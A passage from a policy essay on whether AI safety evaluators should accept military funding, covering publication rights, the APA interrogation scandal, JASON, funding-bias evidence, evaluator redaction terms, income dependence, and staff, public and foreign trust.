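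The extent of the protection depends partly on which Pentagon budget category funds the work. Category 6.1 pays for basic research, 6.2 for applied research, and 6.3 for advanced technology development, such as building and testing a prototype. Under the 2010 memorandum, work funded under 6.1 normally counts as fundamental wherever it takes place, and work funded under 6.2 normally does if it takes place on a university campus. There is no such presumption for work funded under 6.3.

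These rules help a university more than a nonprofit. If each had a 6.2 contract to find out why language models misreport numbers, the university could presume it was free to publish, but the nonprofit would have to negotiate. Neither should expect protection for red-teaming a model the Pentagon is about to deploy, because that work is closer to product testing than to research. AICRAFT's 6.1 funding gave its participants a good argument for being allowed to publish.

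Export rules exempt fundamental research because researchers are free to publish it. A nonprofit may lose that exemption by signing a contract that lets the sponsor approve its papers. If the work involves controlled technology, the nonprofit might then need a licence before discussing it with a colleague from Shanghai.

### The psychologists and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted a policy on interrogation that suited the Pentagon, though no secrecy rule made it do so. By 2005 newspapers had reported that psychologists were advising interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, where the United States held terrorism suspects. The APA appointed a task force to decide whether this was ethical, and it met for a weekend that June. Six of the nine voting members worked for or advised military or intelligence agencies. The task force concluded that psychologists could ethically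 advise on interrogations for national security. The APA's board approved the report within days, without waiting for the association's larger governing council.

In a 2014 book, the journalist James Risen accused the association of working with the Bush administration to justify the programme. The association hired David Hoffman, a former prosecutor, to investigate. His team interviewed 148 people and reviewed more than 50,000 documents. In a report that became public in July 2015, Hoffman concluded that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had colluded with people at the Pentagon to keep the association's guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own.

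Much of the evidence was in emails. Behnke had worked out positions and wording with Colonel Morgan Banks, an army psychologist on the task force, and the two coordinated for years afterwards. Some members without military ties wanted the guidelines to rely on international human rights law and to name forbidden techniques, but the final text stayed general. Russell Newman, who ran the association's office for practising psychologists, joined the discussions although his wife, Debra Dunivin, was an army psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo. Behnke later helped train interrogators under a Pentagon contract that the board, according to Hoffman, did not know about.

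Hoffman thought the main motive was "to align APA and curry favor with DOD". The Pentagon employed many psychologists, and in the 1990s it had trained a few of them to prescribe drugs, a right the profession wanted more widely. Hoffman found no evidence that the association's officials knew about abusive interrogations, but he thought they had deliberately avoided finding out. In his account, the officials knew whose goodwill they wanted, asked a colonel what would be acceptable, and wrote that. This account doesn't depend on the Pentagon having given an order or threatened to withdraw anything.

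The American Psychological Association could have told its members not to take part directly in interrogations, as the American Psychiatric Association did in May 2006. The following month the Pentagon said it would rather use psychologists. In 2008 about 59% of the psychological association's members who voted supported a ban on working at sites that violated international law, with exceptions such as working for the detainees themselves, but the association did little to enforce it. After the Hoffman report, its council voted 157 to 1 in August 2015 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of that year the Pentagon had sharply reduced their role at Guantánamo.

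People whom Hoffman named reject his account. Behnke, Banks, Newman, Dunivin and Larry James, a retired army colonel, sued the association, Hoffman and his law firm for defamation in 2017, and the courts spent years on procedural questions. The five argue that the Pentagon had issued rules against abuse by June 2005, and that Banks and Dunivin had helped write some of them. They say Hoffman overlooked those rules and mistook ordinary consultation with experts for collusion.

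They may be right that nobody meant to permit torture. But by arguing that the guidelines matched the Pentagon's rules, they largely concede the point about independence, because such guidelines add nothing if the Pentagon relaxes its rules. OpenAI's original contract wording had the same weakness.

An evaluator's director could slide into this by asking a friendly official which findings would be "helpful". One precaution is to give the board a record of every conversation with the funder about a draft. The person who negotiates the next contract also shouldn't edit the report on the current one.

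Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger remedy in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They observe that institutions leave decisions about taking military money and publishing results to individual researchers, who may damage their careers by objecting. They want universities to set up committees that could block the transfer or military use of research and protect people who refuse. They acknowledge that hostile interests could capture such a committee. The psychologists' task force suggests how easily that could happen, so the rules for choosing members would matter at least as much as the committee's powers.

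### JASON's independence and its contract

JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, protects its independence mainly through its choice of members. Existing members elect new ones, and the group decides which studies to accept. Most members are professors with security clearances who meet for several weeks each summer. Their universities pay their salaries, so their livelihoods don't depend on pleasing the military. In 2002 DARPA, then JASON's main sponsor, wanted it to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON refused, DARPA stopped sponsoring the group, and another Pentagon office took over the contract.

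JASON has less freedom to publish. It can choose its questions and reach its own conclusions, but many of its reports are secret. In a 1967 report that the public couldn't read until 2003, four members argued that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would harm the United States.

In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON's work, that it would not renew the contract. It said it expected to need only one study and that a broader contract no longer made economic sense. Some observers suspected that officials were tired of sceptical advice, but no proof has emerged. Other agencies were affected too, because they had been commissioning their own studies through the same contract, which was the only one JASON had.

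The National Nuclear Security Administration, one of those customers, gave JASON a temporary contract within weeks, and JASON survived. That December, JASON completed a study for the National Science Foundation on foreign influence in research that recommended reaffirming Directive 189. An AI evaluator could copy JASON's control over membership, but unlike JASON's professors, its staff would usually depend on it for their salaries.

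### Whether the funder changes the results

Most of the good statistics on how funders influence findings come from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

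Other work has found much larger differences. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Tobacco companies were fighting for their survival, though, and may have chosen authors who already agreed with them.

These figures don't transfer directly to defence. A drug company sells the product it is testing, whereas a ministry buys the AI model, and its own soldiers will suffer if the model fails. But the office that pays for the test may also run the programme that depends on a good result. There seems to be no comparable study of how defence funding affects AI evaluation, so nobody knows the size or even the direction of the effect.

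The way the bias works may carry over better. Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, which suggests that sponsors influence things those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare against and which results to publish. An evaluator could likewise run every test honestly and still produce a biased result if it let the ministry choose only easy tests. The evaluator can guard against this by fixing its test plan before it sees the system and giving a dated copy to someone outside both organisations.

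### What AI evaluators can now publish

AI companies and evaluators have recently been negotiating over the same issues. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades companies' safety practices, that evaluators could publish freely about a released model but needed approval to publish results from testing it before release. That October METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft from a review, but said the review's conclusions had not changed.

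In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR broader access, similar to an employee's, and the team will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

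Two METR reviews from that autumn show that having the right to redact is different from using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic cut nothing. Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

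The likely reason is that the later review drew on extensive private data, some of which could have helped competitors, whereas the earlier one drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. An evaluator that enters a classified programme should likewise expect to learn more but be able to disclose less of what it learns.

METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement shows readers that Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, even though they can't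 check all of METR's reasoning.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Apollo's statement of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

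Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will study at least one model that exists only inside the company but can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results. METR and Goodfire are also among the four assessors. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

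Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. That is a demanding standard for such terms. METR's November assessment fell well short of it, and a report on a classified system would usually fall further short.

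### Terms that a defence body could accept

The Pentagon can negotiate such terms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) recommends "other transactions", agreements that the Pentagon can negotiate more freely than contracts under ordinary purchasing rules. The table lists terms from the recent agreements, with estimates of how a defence body would respond to them.

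| Term | Where it is in use | Could a defence body accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI with Apollo Research | Yes. The US secrecy order already forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment |
| Cuts only within categories fixed in advance | Anthropic with METR | Yes. Military programmes already have guides to what is secret, though an evaluator may need a clearance to read them |
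| A right to say that cuts happened and whether they mattered | Anthropic with METR; OpenAI with Apollo Research and Transluce | Probably, if the system's existence is public |
| A public account of the access requested and refused | OpenAI with Transluce | In general terms |
| The full report to an oversight body | OpenAI with Transluce | Probably, if it goes to cleared staff of an inspector general or a parliamentary committee |
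| Staff remarks only with formal confirmation | OpenAI with Apollo Research | Yes, though officers may then confirm very little |
| No results about internal-only models | OpenAI with Transluce | Gladly, but this could cover almost every military system, so the evaluator should refuse |

A defence body will also insist on seeing the report first. The evaluator should ask for a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which it may publish anything that officials haven't classified. It should also ask who settles disagreements. Under the US order, a cleared researcher who thinks officials have wrongly classified something can challenge the decision and appeal to an interagency panel. An evaluator without clearances may not know what to challenge.

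Someone other than the evaluator can also judge the redactions. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable. An inspector general could do the same for a military report and publish a paragraph on whether the redactions had changed its meaning.

In the example of the ministry's summarising model, the evaluator could publish its method and try it on a public model before signing anything, so that nobody can classify that part later. It could also agree the form of its final statement in advance. For instance, the evaluator might state that it completed 12 of 15 planned tests, that the ministry withheld the results of four, and that its conclusion depends on two of those. The public would learn much less from this than from a full report, but the ministry couldn't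 pass it off as approval. If the ministry won't allow even that, the evaluator should treat the work as private advice and forbid any public description of it as independent testing.

### How much defence income an organisation can afford to lose

A right to publish is of little use to managers who can't afford to lose the funder's money. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year, receives $3 million of that from a defence contract and has $2 million in reserve. If the contract ends and nothing else changes, the nonprofit will be short by $250,000 a month and its reserve will last eight months. A foundation may take that long to decide on a grant. A director who knows this will be thinking about the payroll while reading a draft that harshly criticises a system the ministry favours.

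With the same costs and the same reserve, a smaller share of defence income gives the director more time:

| Defence income | Share of budget | Monthly gap if it ends | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50% | $417,000 | under 5 months |
| $3 million | 30% | $250,000 | 8 months |
| $2 million | 20% | $167,000 | 12 months |
| $1.5 million | 15% | $125,000 | 16 months |
| $1 million | 10% | $83,000 | 24 months |
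| $500,000 | 5% | $42,000 | 48 months |

If the funder's share is halved, the nonprofit's reserve can replace the lost money for twice as long. Other professions start to worry about a single client when its share reaches 10% to 15%. At that level, this nonprofit would have between 16 months and two years, which is probably enough to find other money without dismissing anyone. At 30%, it would need a $4 million reserve to last 16 months.

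Some costs would end with the contract. If $1.2 million of the $3 million paid for computing and temporary staff, the gap would fall to $150,000 a month and the reserve would last about 13 months. But donors may have given part of the reserve for other projects. If the nonprofit could freely spend only $1 million, that would last four months at the original gap of $250,000 a month. The nonprofit should do this calculation and decide on the largest share it will accept before negotiating.

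An evaluator could also work without a fee, as METR does for AI companies. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Few evaluators could do the same, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Several defence contracts are not necessarily safer than one, because the same person may be able to end them all. President Trump's order against Anthropic, for example, applied to every federal agency on the same day. A nonprofit that gets $1 million, or 10% of its income, from each of an army, a research agency and an intelligence service should count them as a single client at 30% if one person can end all three contracts.

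## Keeping the trust of staff, the public and foreign colleagues

Even if an evaluator keeps its right to publish and holds its defence income under 10%, people may stop believing it. The defence partner can judge it by its work, but its staff, the public and colleagues abroad usually have less evidence to judge it by. Pollsters have collected many opinions on military AI, but people often acted more mildly afterwards than their answers suggested.

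### Staff and the wider field

In spring 2020, two years after Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at American companies about such work. It contacted about 4,000 people, and 160 (4%) responded. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% of respondents felt positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects in general, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

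The answers varied much more by project. Each respondent read about one of five invented contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% (8 of 19) of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to help American soldiers fight. Because so few people read about the headsets, the true figure for that project could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 64%. For disaster relief, it could be from 65% to 95%. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

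The respondents' main worry was how the Pentagon would use their work. Few chose bad reactions from their peers as a reason not to work with it. A majority said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, which helps to explain why AICRAFT's defenders emphasized its 6.1 (basic research) funding.

CSET later compared these results with a 2021 RAND survey, which received 1,178 responses from software engineers, a response rate of 1.1%. Most of the engineers were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. (CSET's comparison also gives different figures for its own survey, 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%.) At least 96% of the people invited to either survey did not respond, and nobody knows whether they would have answered differently. The contracts in question were also hypothetical,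 so respondents lost nothing by turning them down. Nobody appears to have repeated these surveys since the disputes of 2026, or to have asked AI safety researchers the same questions separately.

The disputes give some idea of what staff will do. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They urged their employers to keep the same two limits as Anthropic, and warned that the Pentagon was making each company fear that the others would give in. In effect they wanted the companies to refuse together, as the ten evaluators in the earlier example would have to. OpenAI signed its agreement within days. In March more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic's lawsuit in a personal capacity. In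 April several hundred Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead.

Far fewer people resigned. The best-known was Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and left in early March. She thought AI had an important role in national security, but objected that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy before announcing the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already conceded part of this, saying he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026).

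Most signatories may have stayed because they did not feel strongly enough to leave, thought they could do more from inside, or had shares to lose. A small evaluator shouldn't find the few resignations very reassuring, because one resignation from a staff of ten removes a tenth of its people. In the 2020 survey, a fifth of respondents said they would avoid working on the contract themselves if their employer bid for it. A written right to opt out would let such staff do that. It wouldn't have satisfied Kalinowski, who objected to how the company decided, so the evaluator should also show staff the draft terms while it can still change them.

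People in the field have also argued about whether to keep sending others to work at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, runs a job board that lists AI safety roles. In *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, an online discussion among people who follow such advice, one participant wanted 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job and amend any article that recommended working there. Another replied that the case for working at OpenAI had never depended on trusting the company, and that a good safety team matters a great deal if OpenAI may build a superintelligent system.

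A critic replied that 80,000 Hours should say so openly if this was the argument. The critic also wanted it to warn applicants that OpenAI had repeatedly proved untrustworthy, and that they would need strong morals to resist what they heard inside the company. Another person doubted that most machine learning engineers had the temperament for this.

The argument about superintelligence is serious, but it would justify a safety job at any sufficiently capable company, however that company behaved, so a job board can't use it to decide when to stop listing a company's jobs. Removing the jobs has a different drawback. If everyone who worries about OpenAI's conduct stays away, its safety team will consist of people who don't worry about it. Listing the jobs with a frank warning seems better than removing them or listing them without one. An evaluator with a defence contract could put a similar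 warning in its own job advertisements before somebody else does.

### What the public says

Most Americans favour some limits on military AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. On 25 February 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees. When the alternative was giving the military full access for national security, 53% sided with the companies and 29% with the military.

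Two weeks later Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) also included a compromise option for its 1,541 registered voters. With that option, 42% would let the company decide, 23% wanted the two sides to work something out, and 17% would let the military use the technology regardless. The samples differ, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable, but support for the companies seems to shrink as the choice becomes more realistic. This is a reason for caution about campaigners' own polls. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, found that three quarters of Americans favoured limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reported that 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access.

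Attitudes also depend on what AI is used for. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. They split almost evenly, 45% to 44%, on its use in surveillance for security purposes. Opposition to AI targeting was 69% among adults born from 1997 onwards, a generation safety organisations will be recruiting from for years.

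The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has become partisan. Change Research found that 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%. An evaluator that publicly takes a side may lose one party's trust without gaining the other's. Something similar happened after the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. According to *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted American scientists in general somewhat less, though most of those scientists had no part in the endorsement. Biden supporters did not trust them significantly more.

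None of these polls included a question about outsiders who test military AI. The closest was ITIF's question about whom people trust on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each, and 25% were not sure. That is mildly encouraging for evaluators, although 22% is still a small share. Many of these opinions could easily change, because more than half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

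### What users did

On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, also found that one-star reviews rose almost ninefold that Saturday. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. But some of that fall was probably due to the weekend, since daily use was only 2% below its level a week earlier.

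Anthropic gained many users at the same time. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and Anthropic told Fortune that more than a million people were signing up each day.

It is harder to establish how long the effect lasted, because other things were happening at the same time. ChatGPT was already losing ground to Google and others before the agreement, as Nolan (2026) reported in early February in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Its share of the American mobile market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, which called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". Anthropic had also run Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put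 advertising in ChatGPT, though Free Press Journal (2026) considered the Pentagon dispute a bigger cause of Claude's growth.

Card payments give some idea of the longer-term effects. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* cites data showing that OpenAI was still gaining paid subscribers quickly after the spike in uninstalls. By June, Claude had about 75% more paying American consumers than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The QuitGPT boycott was still going that month, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). So refusing the Pentagon probably helped Anthropic more than agreeing with it hurt OpenAI.

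A nonprofit evaluator has no consumer app that people can delete in protest. It could instead lose donors, job applicants and the companies that give it access, and they would leave quietly. A foundation, for example, might not renew a grant. Since no one else will publish figures on declined job offers, the evaluator could track how many candidates turn it down and ask them why.

### Whether military money makes findings less believable

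No experiment seems to have tested whether a defence contract makes people doubt an AI safety finding. The closest evidence is about other sciences and other funders, and it suggests that a funder's control over publication harms trust more than public money does.

Michaud and Turri (2018), in *Values and Credibility in Science Communication*, recruited Americans online to read short stories about scientists and rate the scientists' credibility from 1 to 6. In one experiment, 140 people read about scientists studying how a new industrial facility affected the environment. The average rating was 4.07 among readers told that government scientists in that country needed official permission to publish, and 4.57 among those told that they needed no permission. The rule alone was enough to lower the ratings, since it made no significant difference whether the scientists had found the facility helpful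 or harmful.

In another experiment, 242 people read about a laboratory studying air pollution from traffic. When the laboratory recommended major changes, it scored 4.46 with government funding and 3.94 with funding from a company called Fuel Inc. A laboratory funded by both scored as well as one funded by the government alone. This doesn't show that defence contracts would be equally safe, because the government in the story had no obvious stake in the findings. A ministry that pays for a test of its own AI model is in much the same position as Fuel Inc.

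In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans similar questions. They described a research paper, then revealed something about its authors or data and measured how much trust in its conclusions changed.

| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data kept the right to review the results | −52% |
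| An author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| An author was seeking a job with an organisation that benefits from the findings | −42% |
| An author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An author had been an expert witness for a private plaintiff | −28% |
| An author had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice | −15% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

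A fee 100 times larger reduced trust by only seven more percentage points, so even a small defence contract may reduce trust in an evaluator. The right to review, which an evaluator can negotiate, matters far more than the size of the fee.

A conflict of interest lowered trust in a paper by 30% on average, but the full loss is larger, because readers who know nothing about a paper's authors already allow for some chance of a conflict. Barrios and colleagues found that 59% of recent papers in a leading economics journal had one. In a simplified calculation, set trust in an average paper at 100 and trust in a paper with a known conflict at 70. If 59% of papers have a conflict, trust in the other 41% must be about 143 for the average to be 100 (0.59 × 70 + 0.41 × 143 ≈ 100). Readers would then trust a paper with a conflict about 49% as much as one without (70 ÷ 143), which fits Barrios and colleagues'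 estimate of less than half.

Researchers without conflicts of interest lose trust too, because readers who can't tell which papers are affected discount them all equally. If one AI evaluator hides a defence contract and it becomes public, readers may trust every other evaluator less.

These results come from invented cases in economics, and the respondents did not have to act on their answers. People may be more or less suspicious of an army than of the Department of Justice. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports that most people think scientists give defence and military technology too much priority, though people in many African and Asian countries want it to have higher priority. University groups may have the most trust to lose, because people trust university scientists more than those in government or industry, according to earlier research cited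 in *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023).

*Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that in 2023, 70% of American adults thought scientists would not publish a study that went against the interests of the organisation running it. An evaluator can use this expectation by publishing a result that its defence partner plainly dislikes. Most readers won't expect that, and they may remember it.

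### Foreign colleagues

An organization with ties to one country's armed forces can still talk to that country's rivals. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, and their scientists went on to work together for years on securing Russia's nuclear material. Neither side was neutral, but each knew whom the other worked for, and both governments approved of the work and feared that someone might steal the material.

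Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts work in a similar way. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security, and retired officers from both countries have taken part. Their military experience is useful because they understand how commanders think and can pass ideas back to them. The two institutions have published a shared glossary of AI terms. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject that unofficial experts had been discussing for years. No one outside the two governments can say how much the experts contributed to the agreement.

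The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together well-known Western and Chinese AI scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed limits for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The participants are mostly civilian academics, and their statements carry weight because they don't appear to speak for any army. A researcher who took on classified defence work might still be invited, but colleagues would have to wonder what she could no longer tell them and what she might report back to the military.

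Convening a meeting is harder than attending one, because who convenes it may affect which countries sign on. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, held the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. About 60 countries endorsed its call to action, including the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the same summit, the US State Department launched its own declaration on the military use of AI. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The two texts differ, so the sponsor may not be the whole reason China endorsed only the first.

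A suitable host isn't enough if governments have lost interest. China declined to endorse the outcome of the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Nothing suggests that the United States refused because it distrusted Spain.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) offers another model. In 2024 it set up a round table on AI, security and ethics with Microsoft, a large Pentagon supplier, as its partner. Experts from China and Russia have taken part alongside Americans. Microsoft probably could not have helped assemble that group without the name of a UN body. AI researchers may trust the UN more than the American public does. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers gave the UN an average trust score of 1.74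 out of 3 for shaping AI in the public interest, and the American public gave it 1.06.

An evaluator with a defence contract should therefore expect to attend meetings between rivals as a participant, or to co-host them with a partner from the other side. If hosting such meetings alone is its most useful work, as it may be for some think tanks and university groups, that is a strong reason to turn the contract down.

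### How well the usual remedies work

Organisations that take military money usually promise to disclose it. In a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults, described in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 63% said that whether scientists disclose their funders matters when deciding whether to believe a finding. But people who learn who funded a finding tend to trust it less, according to Barrios and colleagues and earlier studies of industry funding cited in *Values in environmental research*. Not disclosing is riskier still, because alleging a conflict of interest can damage a scientific claim about as much as alleging fraud, according to *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*.

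Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested about $20. When these advisers knew the guessers would be told about this incentive, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning excused them. The guessers who were told discounted the advice, but not enough, and guessed less accurately than those who weren't told.

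An evaluator is rarely paid more for being wrong, so the effect on its staff would probably be smaller. But a director who has published the contract may feel that the matter is closed and become less careful about who edits the report. Publishing the contract probably won't win her praise, but she should still do it because readers can't allow for a contract they don't know about.

Evidence for waiving the partner's right to review is stronger than evidence for disclosure. In the experiment by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52% when the partner had a right to review and rose by 12% when it didn't. Few defence bodies will waive review entirely, and nobody has tested whether readers would trust the work more under a partial waiver, such as one that allows cuts only within categories fixed in advance. This gives the evaluator another reason to publish its method, with results on a public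 model, before it signs any agreement.

Publishing a policy on military work takes little effort and probably does a little good. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and a few weeks later Aiken and colleagues asked 72 AI professionals about them. Two thirds had never heard of the principles. More than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to take Pentagon work, but almost all the rest said they were now more willing. A safety organisation's policy would have more effect if people could tell when the organisation had broken it. They could do that with a policy such as "We will not work on weapons that select targets", but not with one such as "we engage responsibly".

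Outside ethics review has a mixed record. In March 2019 Google announced an external AI ethics council. Employees objected to some of its members, one of whom ran a drone company, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week later. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did better for a time. In 2022 its ethics board recommended against a trial of Taser-carrying drones. The company announced plans for such drones anyway, nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board could not stop the drones, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning publicly. An evaluator that sets up a review panel should let staff comment on proposed members before appointing them, and let members publish their reasons if they resign.

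Some evidence also supports consulting the people affected. In a third experiment, Michaud and Turri described scientists looking for the cause of radiation in lamb. Those who found it after talking to local sheep farmers scored 4.70 for credibility, against 3.92 for those who found it without asking. In the real British case behind the story, scientists solved the problem only after they learned how the sheep grazed. An evaluator could consult military patients about a medical AI system, or groups that record civilian deaths about a targeting system. Those groups may know about errors that the ministry doesn't.

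*War in the Abstract* (Mohapatra, Lydon-Staley and Bassett, 2026) reports an experiment with 801 people in which the language of war made scientific texts slightly less credible and readers slightly less willing to fund the work. An evaluator that already has to explain a defence contract has no reason to describe its work in such language.

Offering the same help to every country is the remedy most likely to reassure foreign colleagues, though nobody has measured its effect. Export law and secrecy rule this out for most work on military systems, so in practice it means publishing. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons safety. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about the electronic locks that stop anyone from arming an American nuclear weapon without authorisation. He hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks, since a stolen or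 misused Soviet bomb would endanger Americans too.

Handing over the device itself is harder. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that American officials had considered giving Pakistan such locks after the September 2001 attacks. There were legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials suspected that American technology might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably have a similar worry about a sealed testing tool from an evaluator that works for the Pentagon, but it would have less to fear from a published test.

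## Recognising failure and leaving

A safety organisation can negotiate good terms and still find, a year or two later, that they no longer protect it. A partner that stops respecting an agreement usually does so gradually and without saying so. Its requests get a little broader and its replies a little slower, and the organisation's managers, who have salaries to pay, find an innocent explanation each time. Any one of those explanations may be right, so the managers need a way to notice when there have been too many.

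### What to watch for

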